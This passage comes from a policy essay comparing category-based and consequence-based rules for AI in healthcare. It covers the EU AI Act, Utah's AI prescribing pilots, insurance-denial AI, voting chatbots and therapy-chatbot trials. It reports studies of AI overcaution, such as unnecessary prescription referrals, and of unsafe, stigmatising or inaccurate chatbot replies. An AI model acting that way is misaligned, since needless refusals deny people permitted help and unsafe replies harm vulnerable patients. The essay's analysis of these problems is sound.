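3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
4. It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing or translating files.

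A system that profiles people is always high-risk, whichever condition it meets.

These exceptions classify tasks by type within a rule about risk. "Narrow procedural task" and "preparatory task" are similar to "administrative support" and "supplementary support" in the Illinois Act, and they raise the same problems of definition. An AI system that sorts job applications alphabetically is clearly doing a procedural task, but ranking them by promise is harder to call preparatory, because the recruiter may never read the lowest-ranked applications.

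The system's provider makes this assessment and must document it, so the company that would have to meet the high-risk requirements is the first to decide whether they apply. The Act requires the European Commission to publish guidelines, originally by February 2026, with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. The current status of those guidelines matters to anyone who plans to rely on an exception.

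Eide and Holt report that an amendment adopted in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk AI. The duties will apply to the Annex III uses from December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2, 2028.

The US federal government has a shorter test for its own agencies. Memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators and give the people affected a way to appeal. The memorandum also lists uses presumed to be high-impact, including patient diagnosis and treatment, but an agency can document why a particular system does not meet the definition.

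The test is whether the AI system is the "principal basis" for a decision, so a system can be high-impact even if an official signs every decision. A benefits officer who approves whatever the software recommends is relying on it as the principal basis, while one who interviews the applicant and then looks at the software's score may not be. Both officers could be using the same product, so an agency has to know how its staff work before it can grade the system. The memorandum binds only federal agencies, but a private clinic could use the same test in its own policy.

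### Multiplying scores or passing every test

Organisations that want a finer grade than "high-risk" or "not high-risk" often score a system on several dimensions and combine the scores. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, do this by multiplication. They designed their framework for AI agents in drug development, and two of their four worked cases are real systems at AstraZeneca. The risk score is

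*R = A × M(reversibility) × M(transparency) × M(patient)*

A is a base score from 1 to 10 that mostly reflects autonomy. A system scores 1 for retrieving a document, 2 for summarising, 5 or 6 for recommending, 7 for carrying out pre-approved actions, and 10 for changing its own decision logic. The multipliers for reversibility and transparency run from 1 to 1.5. The patient multiplier is 1 for no plausible impact, 1.25 for indirect impact, 1.5 where the output may affect who is eligible for a trial, and 3 for direct patient care or safety-critical action. A final score below 5 is low risk. Moderate risk begins at 5, high at 10 and very high at 20, and scores above 35 are critical.

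Applied to the clinic, the formula scores sending a reminder higher than summarizing a note. This reverses the earlier calculation, in which summaries did ten times as much harm as reminders. Sending a reminder is a pre-approved action (7), partly reversible (1.25), transparent (1) and of indirect importance to the patient (1.25), so it scores 10.9, which is high. A note summary counts as a summary (2) and is reversible and transparent (1 each). Even if a medication review counts as direct patient care (3), the summary scores 6, which is moderate.

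Burugupalli and colleagues anticipate this problem and add a "patient floor rule". Anything with a patient multiplier of 3 is at least very high risk, and critical if the base score is 7 or more. The rule puts the summary back above the reminder. The patient multiplier alone now sets the minimum grade, and the multiplication can only raise it.

They also tested how much the grades depend on the multipliers, which they chose for illustration and did not derive from data. A slightly wider set of multipliers left all four cases in the same bands. A narrower set did not:

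| Worked case in VITAL | Original multipliers | Narrower multipliers |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing diseases and treatments | 10.0, high | 8.8, moderate |
| Choosing trial sites | 6.9, moderate | 6.1, moderate |
| Rescuing slow enrolment | 11.7, high | 8.0, moderate |
| Weighing up trial designs | 30.4, very high | 17.6, high |

Three of the four cases dropped a band. The first and third swapped ranks, while the highest and lowest kept theirs. It seems fair to trust a score like this to separate the extremes, but a clinic shouldn't set different permissions for scores of 9.9 and 10.

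The underlying problem is that most of these scores are ordinal, meaning they rank things without measuring the distance between them. Suppose the clinic rates likelihood and severity from 1 to 3 and multiplies the two. Reminder errors are common (3) but minor (1), so they score 3. Summary errors are rare (1) and moderately severe (2), so they score 2, and reminders look worse. Now the clinic changes its severity labels from 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 5 and 20. The labels are in the same order and nobody has learned anything new about either task, but summaries now look worse, with a score of 5 against 3 for reminders.

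The expected-harm formula avoids this fault because counts and percentages are real quantities. Its weak point is the harm per error, because the multiplication is valid only if 50 units of harm are fifty times as bad as one. Most people are sure that a wrong dose is worse than a wasted trip, but much less sure how many times worse.

Eide and Holt reject all arithmetic on ordinal scores. In their scheme, each task's profile sets a minimum level for every critical ability, and a robot must reach all of them. Their worked example is helping a patient from a bed to a wheelchair. The robot needs level 3 out of 4 for controlling its grip, detecting distress, positioning the patient and obtaining consent, and level 4 for detecting a fall. An imagined "System X" meets every requirement except fall detection, where it reaches only level 2, so it cannot be certified. If System X had top marks on the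 other four abilities, it would average 3.6, above the average requirement of 3.2, and a scheme based on averages could approve it despite its inadequate fall detection.

One strict pass-or-fail test can override all the others. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* scores agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions and puts an agent in the top risk tier if it scores 3 on any of them. One dimension is data sensitivity, and regulated data scores 3. In a US clinic, nearly everything the AI handles is regulated health data, so the reminder and the reply about self-harm would both be in the top tier. The framework also calculates an average, but as written the average can't change the tier. An agent is low-risk only if every score is 1, in which case the average is also 1.

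A clinic probably does best with a few pass-or-fail tests, used only for failures it would never accept in exchange for better performance elsewhere. It can rank the remaining tasks by priority with a rough score, as long as nobody treats the score as a measurement.

Both methods also need raters who agree. Eide and Holt measure agreement with a statistic called weighted kappa, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce. They require at least 0.8 for abilities critical to safety and 0.7 for the others. The lower end of the confidence interval must meet these minimums, so a lucky result from a few ratings isn't enough.

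If raters can't agree on an ability, the scheme requires supervision instead of certifying it. In one illustration, two evaluators rate how well a robot preserves a patient's dignity and reach a kappa of only 0.58, so a person must watch over that aspect of every transfer. This is a sensible way to handle disagreement, and a clinic can copy it without the statistics by having two people grade each task separately. If they differ, the task gets the stricter supervision until they can explain why.

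Burugupalli and colleagues have not yet measured whether independent raters using their framework reach the same risk tier. They plan to do so in a study of three to five systems over 12 to 18 months.

### Utah's renewal pilot

A category rule normally allows only licensed people to prescribe. State and federal law do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements for a few companies and set limits based on risk instead, and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

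The first such pilot began in January 2026 with the company Doctronic, several months before the state's agreement with Legion on psychiatric medicines. Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars the AI from starting a new prescription, changing a treatment plan or handling controlled or addictive substances. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic's co-founder said the company restricted the pilot to 191 common drugs and left out all injectables as a precaution.

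Supervision loosens over three phases. In the first, a physician must approve every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, the company checks 10 percent of cases, and in the third it checks a random sample.

Accounts differ on when the first phase ends. Medical Economics (2026) reports that physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, while *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) refers to the first 250 patients. If 250 patients were the total, there would be little more than one case per drug. Even 250 error-free renewals in one class would rule out only error rates above about 1.2 percent. An error rate of 1.2 percent may be acceptable for an antihistamine but too high for a blood thinner.

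In May the state published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the other 9 percent the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician then reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97 percent of the time. The AI referred the remaining 28 percent of cases to a physician, who considered 31 percent of those referrals overcautious.

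Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended about two renewals that neither physician considered appropriate and referred about nine that did not need referring. The state's AI office is content with the unnecessary referrals for now. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes it as saying that "overcaution is appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

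These numbers are encouraging, but they are not error rates. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The review's design also raised the 97 percent figure, because the second physician saw only the cases in which the first had hesitated, and so could overturn a disagreement with the AI but never an agreement. The physicians also judged each case on the information the AI had collected, so they could easily miss a problem the AI had failed to ask about.

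Some harms would not appear in any single renewal. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension and complained that nobody had consulted it. It also objected that patients who keep refilling a medicine without assessment may stay on an outdated or second-best treatment for months or years. A reviewer could find each renewal reasonable and still miss this harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) replied that a physician was still approving every renewal, which addresses the worry about unsupervised decisions but does less to address harm that builds up over many renewals.

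In May, the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the pilot should require access to the patient's health record. It compared the risks in emergency, urgent and chronic care, categories similar to the rows of the medical software matrix. A missing record is more dangerous in some of these settings than in others.

Severity grading is the weakest part of the arrangement. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported any serious safety incident, and that disagreements between the AI and the clinicians ranged from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. Doctronic assigned these grades using a published rating framework, but it needs low grades to reach the next phase. The grades may well be right, but someone without a stake in the result should assign them. The state has since begun an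 independent review.

The company also has reasons to loosen the limits over time. Its co-founders told Fierce Healthcare that they could tune the system to approve more renewals and that they hoped to add drugs, including some injectables, once the system proved safe. Michelle Mello of Stanford, in a commentary described by TechTarget, warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a tool after adoption without the scrutiny it got at the start. Adding drugs changes how much harm an error can do, and retuning the system changes how often errors occur, so after either change the pilot should return to an earlier phase for the affected cases.

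About seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase.

### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI issue initial prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes the service, which Nolla Health runs for acne patients. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions afterwards until the 500th. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

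This allows the AI a riskier type of work than the renewal pilot does, because starting a treatment requires a diagnosis. In a renewal, a clinician has already made one, and Doctronic's AI is not allowed to start treatments. But errors are probably less harmful here, since a poorly chosen acne cream is unlikely to do as much damage as the wrong blood pressure tablet. Utah has evidently given more weight to the severity of errors, and it lets the skin-treatment AI act without advance approval after only 100 patients. Even if the AI made no errors with those patients, its error rate could still be as high as 3 percent, which is easier to accept for skin creams than for most of the drugs on Doctronic's list.

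The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), made with Nolla, lasts twelve months and states that it does not endorse the company's technology. Patients who suffer physical harm can still sue under any law that the agreement does not waive. The safety protocol is part of the company's proposal, which the state adopted as a schedule to the agreement, so here too the applicant was the first to assess the risks. Utah has not yet published results from this pilot.

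## Where the two rules disagree about the same task

A clinic can check where the two rules disagree once it has a category and a severity grade for each task. The grid below shows both for the ten tasks in the imagined clinic. The rows follow the therapy laws, so reminders are under administrative support even though they go to patients. The columns grade the usual result of a bad error that nobody catches. A minor error takes a phone call to fix, a moderate one costs money or delays care, and a grave one could lead to serious injury or death.

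For simplicity, this comparison assumes that no person reviews what the AI writes. Its session note goes straight into the record, and its reply about side effects goes straight to the patient.

| | Minor | Moderate | Grave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative support | 1. Appointment reminder | 2. Insurance claim | 3. Moving the appointment of a patient who feels worse |
| Supplementary support | 7. Referral list | 4. Session transcript and note | 5. Summary of six notes for the prescriber; 6. Depression questionnaire |
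| Direct contact | 9. Breathing exercise | | 8. Reply about side effects; 10. Night-time message about self-harm |

Some of these grades are debatable. The session note is moderate only if nobody relies on it except the therapist who was in the room. A note from an ambient scribe (software that listens to a session and writes it up) can do more harm once other clinicians use it.

A simple category rule would let AI act alone in the first two rows and forbid it in the third, and a simple consequence rule would do the same by column. The two rules give the same result for six of the ten tasks. Both permit the reminder, the claim, the note and the referral list, and forbid the reply about side effects and the answer to the message about self-harm.

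The category rule permits three tasks that the consequence rule forbids: rescheduling appointments, summarizing records and scoring questionnaires. All three are office or record work in which the AI doesn't discuss the patient's health with the patient, but they can have serious effects. Suppose a patient writes, "I've been feeling a lot worse, can we move Tuesday?" and the AI books the next free slot, nine days later. The calendar is correct, but nobody at the clinic has read the message. A summary that leaves out a bad reaction to a medicine can lead the prescriber to prescribe it again. A depression questionnaire can have a low total even though the patient ticked the box for suicidal thoughts, and a prescriber who gets only the total won't know about them.

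The breathing exercise is the reverse case. The worst likely result is a patient who feels light-headed or bored, but the category rule forbids it because the AI deals with the patient directly.

If severity determines the right answer for each task, the category rule wrongly permits three tasks and wrongly refuses one. The consequence rule makes no mistakes, but only because it uses the same severity grades that define the right answers. A fairer comparison allows for grading errors. A careless manager might grade tasks by how they look and rate as minor both moving an appointment and adding up a questionnaire, while a nervous one might rate the insurance claim and the session note as grave.

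| Rule | Wrongly permitted | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Category rule | 3 (tasks 3, 5 and 6) | 1 (task 9) |
| Consequence rule, correct grades | 0 | 0 |
| Consequence rule, careless grades | 2 (tasks 3 and 6) | 0 |
| Consequence rule, nervous grades | 0 | 2 (tasks 2 and 4) |

Even the badly graded versions make fewer mistakes than the category rule on these ten tasks. Actual laws do somewhat better than that rule, since Colorado makes professionals responsible for reviewing the output of support work and the Illinois ban on detecting mental states may cover tasks 3 and 6. The ten tasks were picked to illustrate a problem, so they can't show how common it is.

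### 557 healthcare skills

*An Empirical Study of Agent Skills for Healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers a much larger set of tasks. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an AI agent loads when a task matches the folder's description. Developers publish skills for others to use, so a collection of them gives some idea of the work people want agents to do.

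The researchers started with all 58,159 skills listed on ClawHub, a public platform, on April 20, 2026. They used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to select the skills mainly about healthcare based on their names and descriptions, excluding general fitness and wellness skills and ambiguous cases. Removing duplicates left 557 skills. The researchers then used a stronger model, GPT-5.4, to label each skill based on its full instructions. The labels covered several dimensions, including how far the skill acts without its user's control and how much its output affects clinical decisions.

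| Effect on clinical decisions | Passive tool | Active assistant | Delegated executor | Supervised actor | Autonomous agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives them | 0 | 23 | 20 | 12 | 1 | 56 |
| Influences them | 2 | 80 | 110 | 59 | 0 | 251 |
| Informs them | 15 | 17 | 27 | 7 | 0 | 66 |
| No clinical impact | 21 | 47 | 87 | 29 | 0 | 184 |
| Total | 38 | 167 | 244 | 107 | 1 | 557 |

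The share of skills that influence or drive decisions does not rise steadily with autonomy. It is 5 percent for passive tools, 62 percent for active assistants, 53 percent for delegated executors and 66 percent for supervised actors. Apart from the passive tools, how freely a skill may act is a poor guide to how much it affects care.

The delegated executors are the most relevant to the clinic. They complete a limited digital task, such as a summary or an assessment, without acting on the outside world. More than half of them still influence or drive clinical decisions, because someone reads the result and acts on it. The clinic's summary for the prescriber is a task of this kind.

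The only autonomous agent is an emergency skill for a user who may be unable to respond. It can record, broadcast the user's location, alert contacts and call for help, all of which the user authorises in advance. A rule requiring human approval during the emergency would make it useless.

GPT-5.4 also gave each skill a general technical risk label, based on the damage it could do by reading data or changing systems. It labelled 177 skills safe, 269 moderate risk, 103 privacy risk and 8 critical risk. These labels are a poor substitute for a clinical grade. At least 196 of the 307 skills that influence or drive clinical decisions have a safe or moderate label, since only 111 skills in the whole set have a privacy or critical one. Only 163 of the 557 skills include a disclaimer or state the limits of their use.

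The study supports grading clinical effect separately from permission to act, but it does not test category rules directly, because Xu and colleagues did not sort the skills by type of communication. They labeled each skill's function, most commonly workflow automation (33 percent), but do not report how many of the workflow automation skills drive decisions. The labels describe what the skills' instructions say, not what happened when someone ran them, so the study did not measure harm. Xu and colleagues also do not report checking the model's labels against human ones. Five contributors wrote a third of the skills, and the most popular skill had only 230 installs, so the figures are better evidence of what developers publish than of what patients and clinics use.

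### Insurance coverage decisions

Reviewing insurance claims is back-office work, but it can determine whether a patient gets treatment. Insurers decide before, during or after care whether to pay for it, often by judging whether it is medically necessary. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) cites a survey of 93 insurers in 16 states, in which 84 percent said they used AI or machine learning for some part of their work.

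A category called "processing insurance claims" would cover AI used by both clinics and insurers, but the severity of an error depends on which of them is using it. If the clinic's software enters the wrong code, the clinic can usually correct and resubmit the claim. If the insurer's software wrongly judges a treatment unnecessary, the patient may have to pay for it or go without.

The best-known lawsuit about this is *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in Minnesota in November 2023. It concerns Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose instead of ordinary Medicare. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used a tool called nH Predict instead of physicians to cut off payment for care after a hospital stay. They say some of them had to pay as much as $70,000 to continue that care, according to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used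 faulty AI to deny coverage advances*.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) instead describes nH Predict as a planning aid that estimates how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility and what the patient will need afterwards. About 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, therapists and similar professionals) may approve coverage but not deny it. Only physicians deny coverage, and the company says they do so without relying on the tool.

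Even on this account, coordinators use the tool's estimates to help set the date of the next coverage review, when they either extend the stay or refer the case to a physician. Choosing that date is scheduling, but it is important because it determines when a patient's coverage next comes into question. If the estimate is too short, the review may come too early, and the patient then depends on the reviewer to judge the case afresh.

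The main dispute is how independently the reviewers judge. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* describes an investigation by the news site STAT, which reported that managers set staff a goal of keeping stays within 1 percent of the tool's forecast. If that is true, requiring a person to sign each decision would do little to protect patients.

The lawsuit may not settle whether the denials were medically wrong. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two remaining claims concern the insurer's contracts, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to produce a wide range of documents, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The U.S. District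 Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) shows that it was still undecided in May whether the case could proceed as a class action, and Georgetown Law lists a further scheduling order from September.

Lawmakers already require human review of some health insurance decisions. Since January 2024, a federal rule has required Medicare Advantage plans to base medical necessity decisions on the individual's circumstances and to have a suitable health professional review them, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists seven state laws on AI in health insurance this year. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* reports that they generally give a person with clinical credentials the final say over denials. Washington's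 law, in force since June, lets only licensed health professionals deny a request on grounds of medical necessity, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*.

These laws mostly restrict denials and leave approvals alone. The paperwork is the same for both, but a wrong approval costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial can leave the patient without treatment. To that extent, the laws are consequence rules. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) describes them alongside the restrictions on AI in therapy, so state legislatures are using both kinds of rule at once.

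Texas combines the two in one statute. According to the American Medical Association, it bars automated systems from making a denial "wholly or partly" but permits AI for administrative support and fraud detection. The word "partly" matters because a law that only stops AI from being the sole basis for a denial allows the software to recommend one and a tired reviewer to agree. An Oklahoma bill had a similar weakness. Mondaq's *State Legislatures Consider Oversight of Artificial Intelligence in Health Insurance Decisions* points out that it required qualified people to review each decision but did not require them to exercise independent judgment.

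The categories in these laws also leave gaps. KFF notes that most of the laws cover decisions about medical necessity, but not necessarily "administrative" denials, such as a finding that the plan excludes the treatment. The patient loses the treatment in either case. Most workers with insurance through an employer are also in plans that the employer funds itself, and federal law probably shields those plans from the state rules. Indiana has extended protection to one billing task. Its law forbids insurers to downcode a claim, or pay it at a lower rate, based solely on AI without a health professional's review.

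### Voting logistics

Questions about where and when to vote seem easy for a chatbot to answer, since they involve no political opinion and officials publish the answers. A category rule for an election office would probably permit them and forbid anything about candidates or disputed results.

Chatbots make mistakes on these questions. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describe an analysis of 151,872 answers from seven AI platforms to common voter questions about the 2026 midterm campaigns. The platforms gave inaccurate and outdated information about both voting and candidates. Accuracy differed substantially between platforms, and there were significant gaps between English and Spanish answers.

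A smaller test in June measured how often models make mistakes about voting procedures alone. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models 15 practical questions for each of ten states, in English and in Spanish. They compared the answers with information they had verified from official sources. In English, 12 percent of the answers were outdated or inaccurate, and another 16 percent were mostly correct but left out something a voter might need, such as a deadline. Meta's model twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. The researchers chose states with recent rule changes and disputes, so the national average may be better.

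They also asked leading questions built on false claims about matters such as voting machines and noncitizen voting. No model endorsed the false claim more than 4 percent of the time, although two hedged in about a fifth of their answers. The two sets of questions were scored differently, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, the models rarely endorsed falsehoods on the subject a cautious category rule would forbid, and they made many mistakes on the one it would permit.

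An error about voting can also be impossible to reverse, since a voter who learns of a registration deadline a day late may lose the chance to vote in that election. The June test measured the error rate but not the total harm, because it did not track how many people acted on a wrong answer, and many would have seen the right date elsewhere.

Human review of every answer is hardly practical for a public chatbot, but OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes another remedy. In October the company connected ChatGPT to voting information that the organisation Democracy Works compiles with state and local officials. A consequence rule could permit answers from such a source and forbid answers from the model's memory, while a rule based only on whether the topic was logistics would treat the two alike.

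### What each kind of mistake costs

A count of mistakes treats them all as equal, but wrongly permitting a summary and wrongly refusing a breathing exercise have different consequences. One way to compare them is to ask what happens if a person does the work instead.

In the earlier invented figures, summaries have a 3 percent error rate and each missed error does 50 units of harm. Without review, each AI summary therefore does 0.03 × 50 = 1.5 units of expected harm. If reading the six notes takes enough of the prescriber's time to do 0.5 units of harm, refusing the AI looks like a good decision, because it avoids the larger harm.

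But people make mistakes too. If the prescriber overlooks something important in 1 percent of cases, the total for the human method is 0.5 + 0.01 × 50 = 1 unit, which is still better than the AI. At 2 percent the two methods are equal, and above that refusing the AI does more harm than good. A clinic that tests only the AI will therefore overestimate the benefit of refusing it.

Suppose 2 percent of the AI's versions of the breathing exercise are poor, and each poor version does half a unit of harm. The expected harm is then 0.01 units per exercise. The burden of a ten-minute phone call from a therapist might be equivalent to 0.3 units, thirty times as much. At eleven at night, the alternative to the AI may be no exercise at all.

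These refusals are also hard to notice. If a bad summary leads to a bad prescription, the patient may complain or a colleague may find the error. A patient who wanted help with breathing and didn't get it probably won't appear in any log, so a clinic that reviews only its incidents will tend to make its rules too strict for harmless contact.

### The case for the category rule

The category rule does worse on the grid, but a clinic can apply it without estimating any error rates. Sorting the seven tasks in the first two rows into categories takes an afternoon, while ruling out an error rate of 1 percent would take about 300 flawless checks per task, or 2,100 in total.

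The voting study suggests that even more work would be needed. De la Fuente and colleagues found that the share of accurate and complete English answers ranged from 61 percent to 89 percent depending on the model. Across all models, the share was 71 percent in English and 55 percent in Spanish. A clinic with Spanish-speaking patients would have to test its AI in both languages and might end up with different permissions for each, whereas a task's category is the same in any language.

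A category rule is also harder to dispute than a risk rule. Under a risk rule, a manager who wants AI to answer patients at night can dispute the error rate, the share of errors that staff catch and the harm per error. Modest changes to all three can make the task look safe. Under a category rule, the manager has to claim that a message to a patient is not contact with a patient. This difference matters most when the person grading the risk would save money if the grade were low.

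People can still dispute how a task is categorized. UnitedHealth calls nH Predict a care support tool, and an insurer can call a denial administrative. But an outsider can judge such a dispute from a description of the work, without the company's error data.

The mistakes of a category rule are at least easy to find before the software is running. A clinic can check its list of permitted office and record tasks for any that could seriously hurt someone. But a consequence rule based on a wrong error rate looks the same as one based on a correct rate until the errors appear.

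## Should some contact be reserved for people whatever the risk?

The strongest defence of the category rule is that some contact should stay with people even if an AI system would make fewer and milder mistakes. This contradicts the assumption, used to compare the two rules, that the severity of an error decides whether AI should do a task.

Public arguments for the therapy laws mix this view with claims about risk. Mario Treto, who heads the department that enforces the Illinois ban, said in an Associated Press story that Newsday carried in September 2025 that therapy requires empathy, clinical judgment and ethical responsibility, "none of which AI can truly replicate right now". The words "right now" suggest that a better model might change the answer. If a better model would remove an objection, the objection is about risk, and a consequence rule can deal with it. We can therefore test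 each argument by asking whether it would still hold if AI did the job better than a therapist.

### The relationship as part of the treatment

The therapeutic alliance is a therapist's bond with a client, together with their agreement on goals and tasks. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ten clinical guidelines and therapy manuals, nine of which stress the alliance. Moore and colleagues argue that a language model can't form one because it has no identity and nothing at stake. Some clients find a chatbot easier to talk to because no person is listening. Moore and colleagues see this as a drawback because these clients get no practice at the discomfort of dealing with another person.

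But clients do report a bond with software. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (2025), Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders to either a chatbot called Therabot or a waiting list. Therabot's users spent about six hours with it on average, and their therapeutic alliance scores were similar to those in ordinary outpatient therapy. *Artificial intelligence in mental health care*, a 2026 review of reviews, found the same for other chatbots.

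These questionnaires measure how the client feels, so they can't show whether a real relationship matters. Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026) came closer to testing that in a trial of a nine-week online course with 263 adults, reported in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*. Some participants got weekly written feedback from a human therapist and others got it from AI, and the researchers misled half of each group about the source. Another group took the course without feedback, and one more was put on a waiting list.

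Social anxiety fell with both kinds of feedback, from about 40 points on a 68-point scale to the twenties. The adjusted difference at the end was 1.15 points in favour of the human therapists. What participants had been led to believe made no detectable difference to their symptoms or to the therapeutic alliance.

This is weaker evidence for AI than it looks. The trial stopped early, with 263 participants instead of the planned 480, and the human therapists' true advantage could have been as large as 5.9 points. The researchers had set 3.3 points as the most they would accept, so they could not conclude that AI was as good. Participants told a human was writing to them were, on average, unsure whether to believe it. The group without feedback also improved about as much as the others, so the feedback may have contributed little, whoever wrote it. Weekly written messages also offer much less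 of a relationship than an hour in a room with a therapist.

If the relationship with a therapist matters because it helps clients recover, trials can test whether an AI system helps them as much, and a good enough system could remove this reason for reserving therapy for people. But some clients also want another person to know and understand them, and they wouldn't be wrong to want that even if an AI system reduced their symptoms just as well. This supports keeping a human therapist for those clients. It is only a weak reason to ban all AI contact, because a client can do an exercise with an AI system between sessions and still see the therapist.

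### What the trials have tested

Therabot reduced symptoms more than being on a waiting list did. According to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), its users' depressive symptoms fell by 51 percent on average, anxiety symptoms by 31 percent and eating-disorder concerns by 19 percent. Part of that improvement might have happened anyway, and the trial did not compare Therabot with a therapist.

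*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) did include human-led treatment. The researchers assigned 977 distressed Israeli students to an AI platform called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. Kai beat group therapy by about two points on a 21-point anxiety scale, but anxiety fell by only 0.9 points in the Kai group and rose by about 1.2 in the other two. Group therapy was a weak comparison because it did no better against anxiety than the waiting list, and the result provides little evidence about how Kai compares with individual therapy.

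Lonely students used Kai about twice as much as the least lonely ones. Students who felt a stronger alliance with the AI improved more, according to Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues' *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, another paper apparently on the same trial. The alliance may have helped them, or students who were getting better may have thought more highly of the AI.

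Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, tested AI without a clinician involved. For three weeks, 147 adults used a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or neither. Both chatbots reduced scores on one of two depression measures compared with no treatment, and neither significantly outperformed the other. The pilot trial was too small to detect modest differences.

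For a clinic, it matters who was in these trials and who was watching.

| Trial | People excluded | Human supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Heinz and colleagues (Therabot) | Those with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis | Staff monitored every conversation |
| Shoshani and colleagues (Kai) | Those with a severe psychiatric disorder or already in psychotherapy | Clinicians reviewed messages that software flagged |
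| Hlynsson and colleagues | Those with significant suicide risk, severe depression or other psychological treatment | A psychologist reviewed every message before it went out |
| Kuta and colleagues | Those in psychiatric treatment | None; automatic safeguards only |

The imagined clinic's patients are already in treatment, so the last three trials would have excluded most or all of them. The trials also excluded many of the people most likely to send a night-time message about self-harm. Their results support testing a supervised tool with patients whose symptoms are mild, but they don't show that AI can answer that message on its own.

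### Unsafe replies

Moore and colleagues tested how models respond to people in serious difficulty, using ten prompts that pointed to suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania or obsessive behaviour, sometimes placed after part of a real therapy transcript. Every model replied appropriately less than 80 percent of the time, while 16 human therapists did so 93 percent of the time. The models struggled most with delusions, and when a client claimed to be dead, none of the main models said that the client was alive. Five chatbots marketed or set up for therapy or support replied appropriately around 50 percent of the time, though each answered only ten prompts.

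The same study tested the models for stigma by describing people with various conditions and asking questions such as whether the model would work closely with the person. GPT-4o gave a stigmatising answer 38 percent of the time and the largest Llama model 75 percent. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that such answers may not predict how a model treats a client.

These models are now well out of date, and Moore and colleagues limited their conclusions to systems like those of April 2025. Newer systems may do much better. In a 2026 study by the company Limbic, 227 people had live sessions with a language model, the same model plus Limbic's software, or a licensed therapist. Clinicians rated the transcripts without knowing which type of session each came from. Limbic's *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* reports that its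 AI reached and exceeded the highest levels of therapeutic performance. The ratings measure the quality of a session, so a system could score well and still mishandle a rare emergency.

Unsafe replies are a good reason to keep AI from answering patients in crisis unsupervised. Even in Therabot's closely watched trial, staff had to step in 15 times over safety concerns and correct 13 inappropriate responses. But this argument depends on risk, so it would no longer hold if those numbers fell far enough in a suitable group of patients.

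### Someone to hold to account

A therapist who harms a client can lose their licence and livelihood. Two professional associations that co-sponsored SB 903, the California bill on AI in therapy, argue that AI lacks the "ethical accountability" of licensed clinicians, whom state boards can discipline (quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 903*, 2026).

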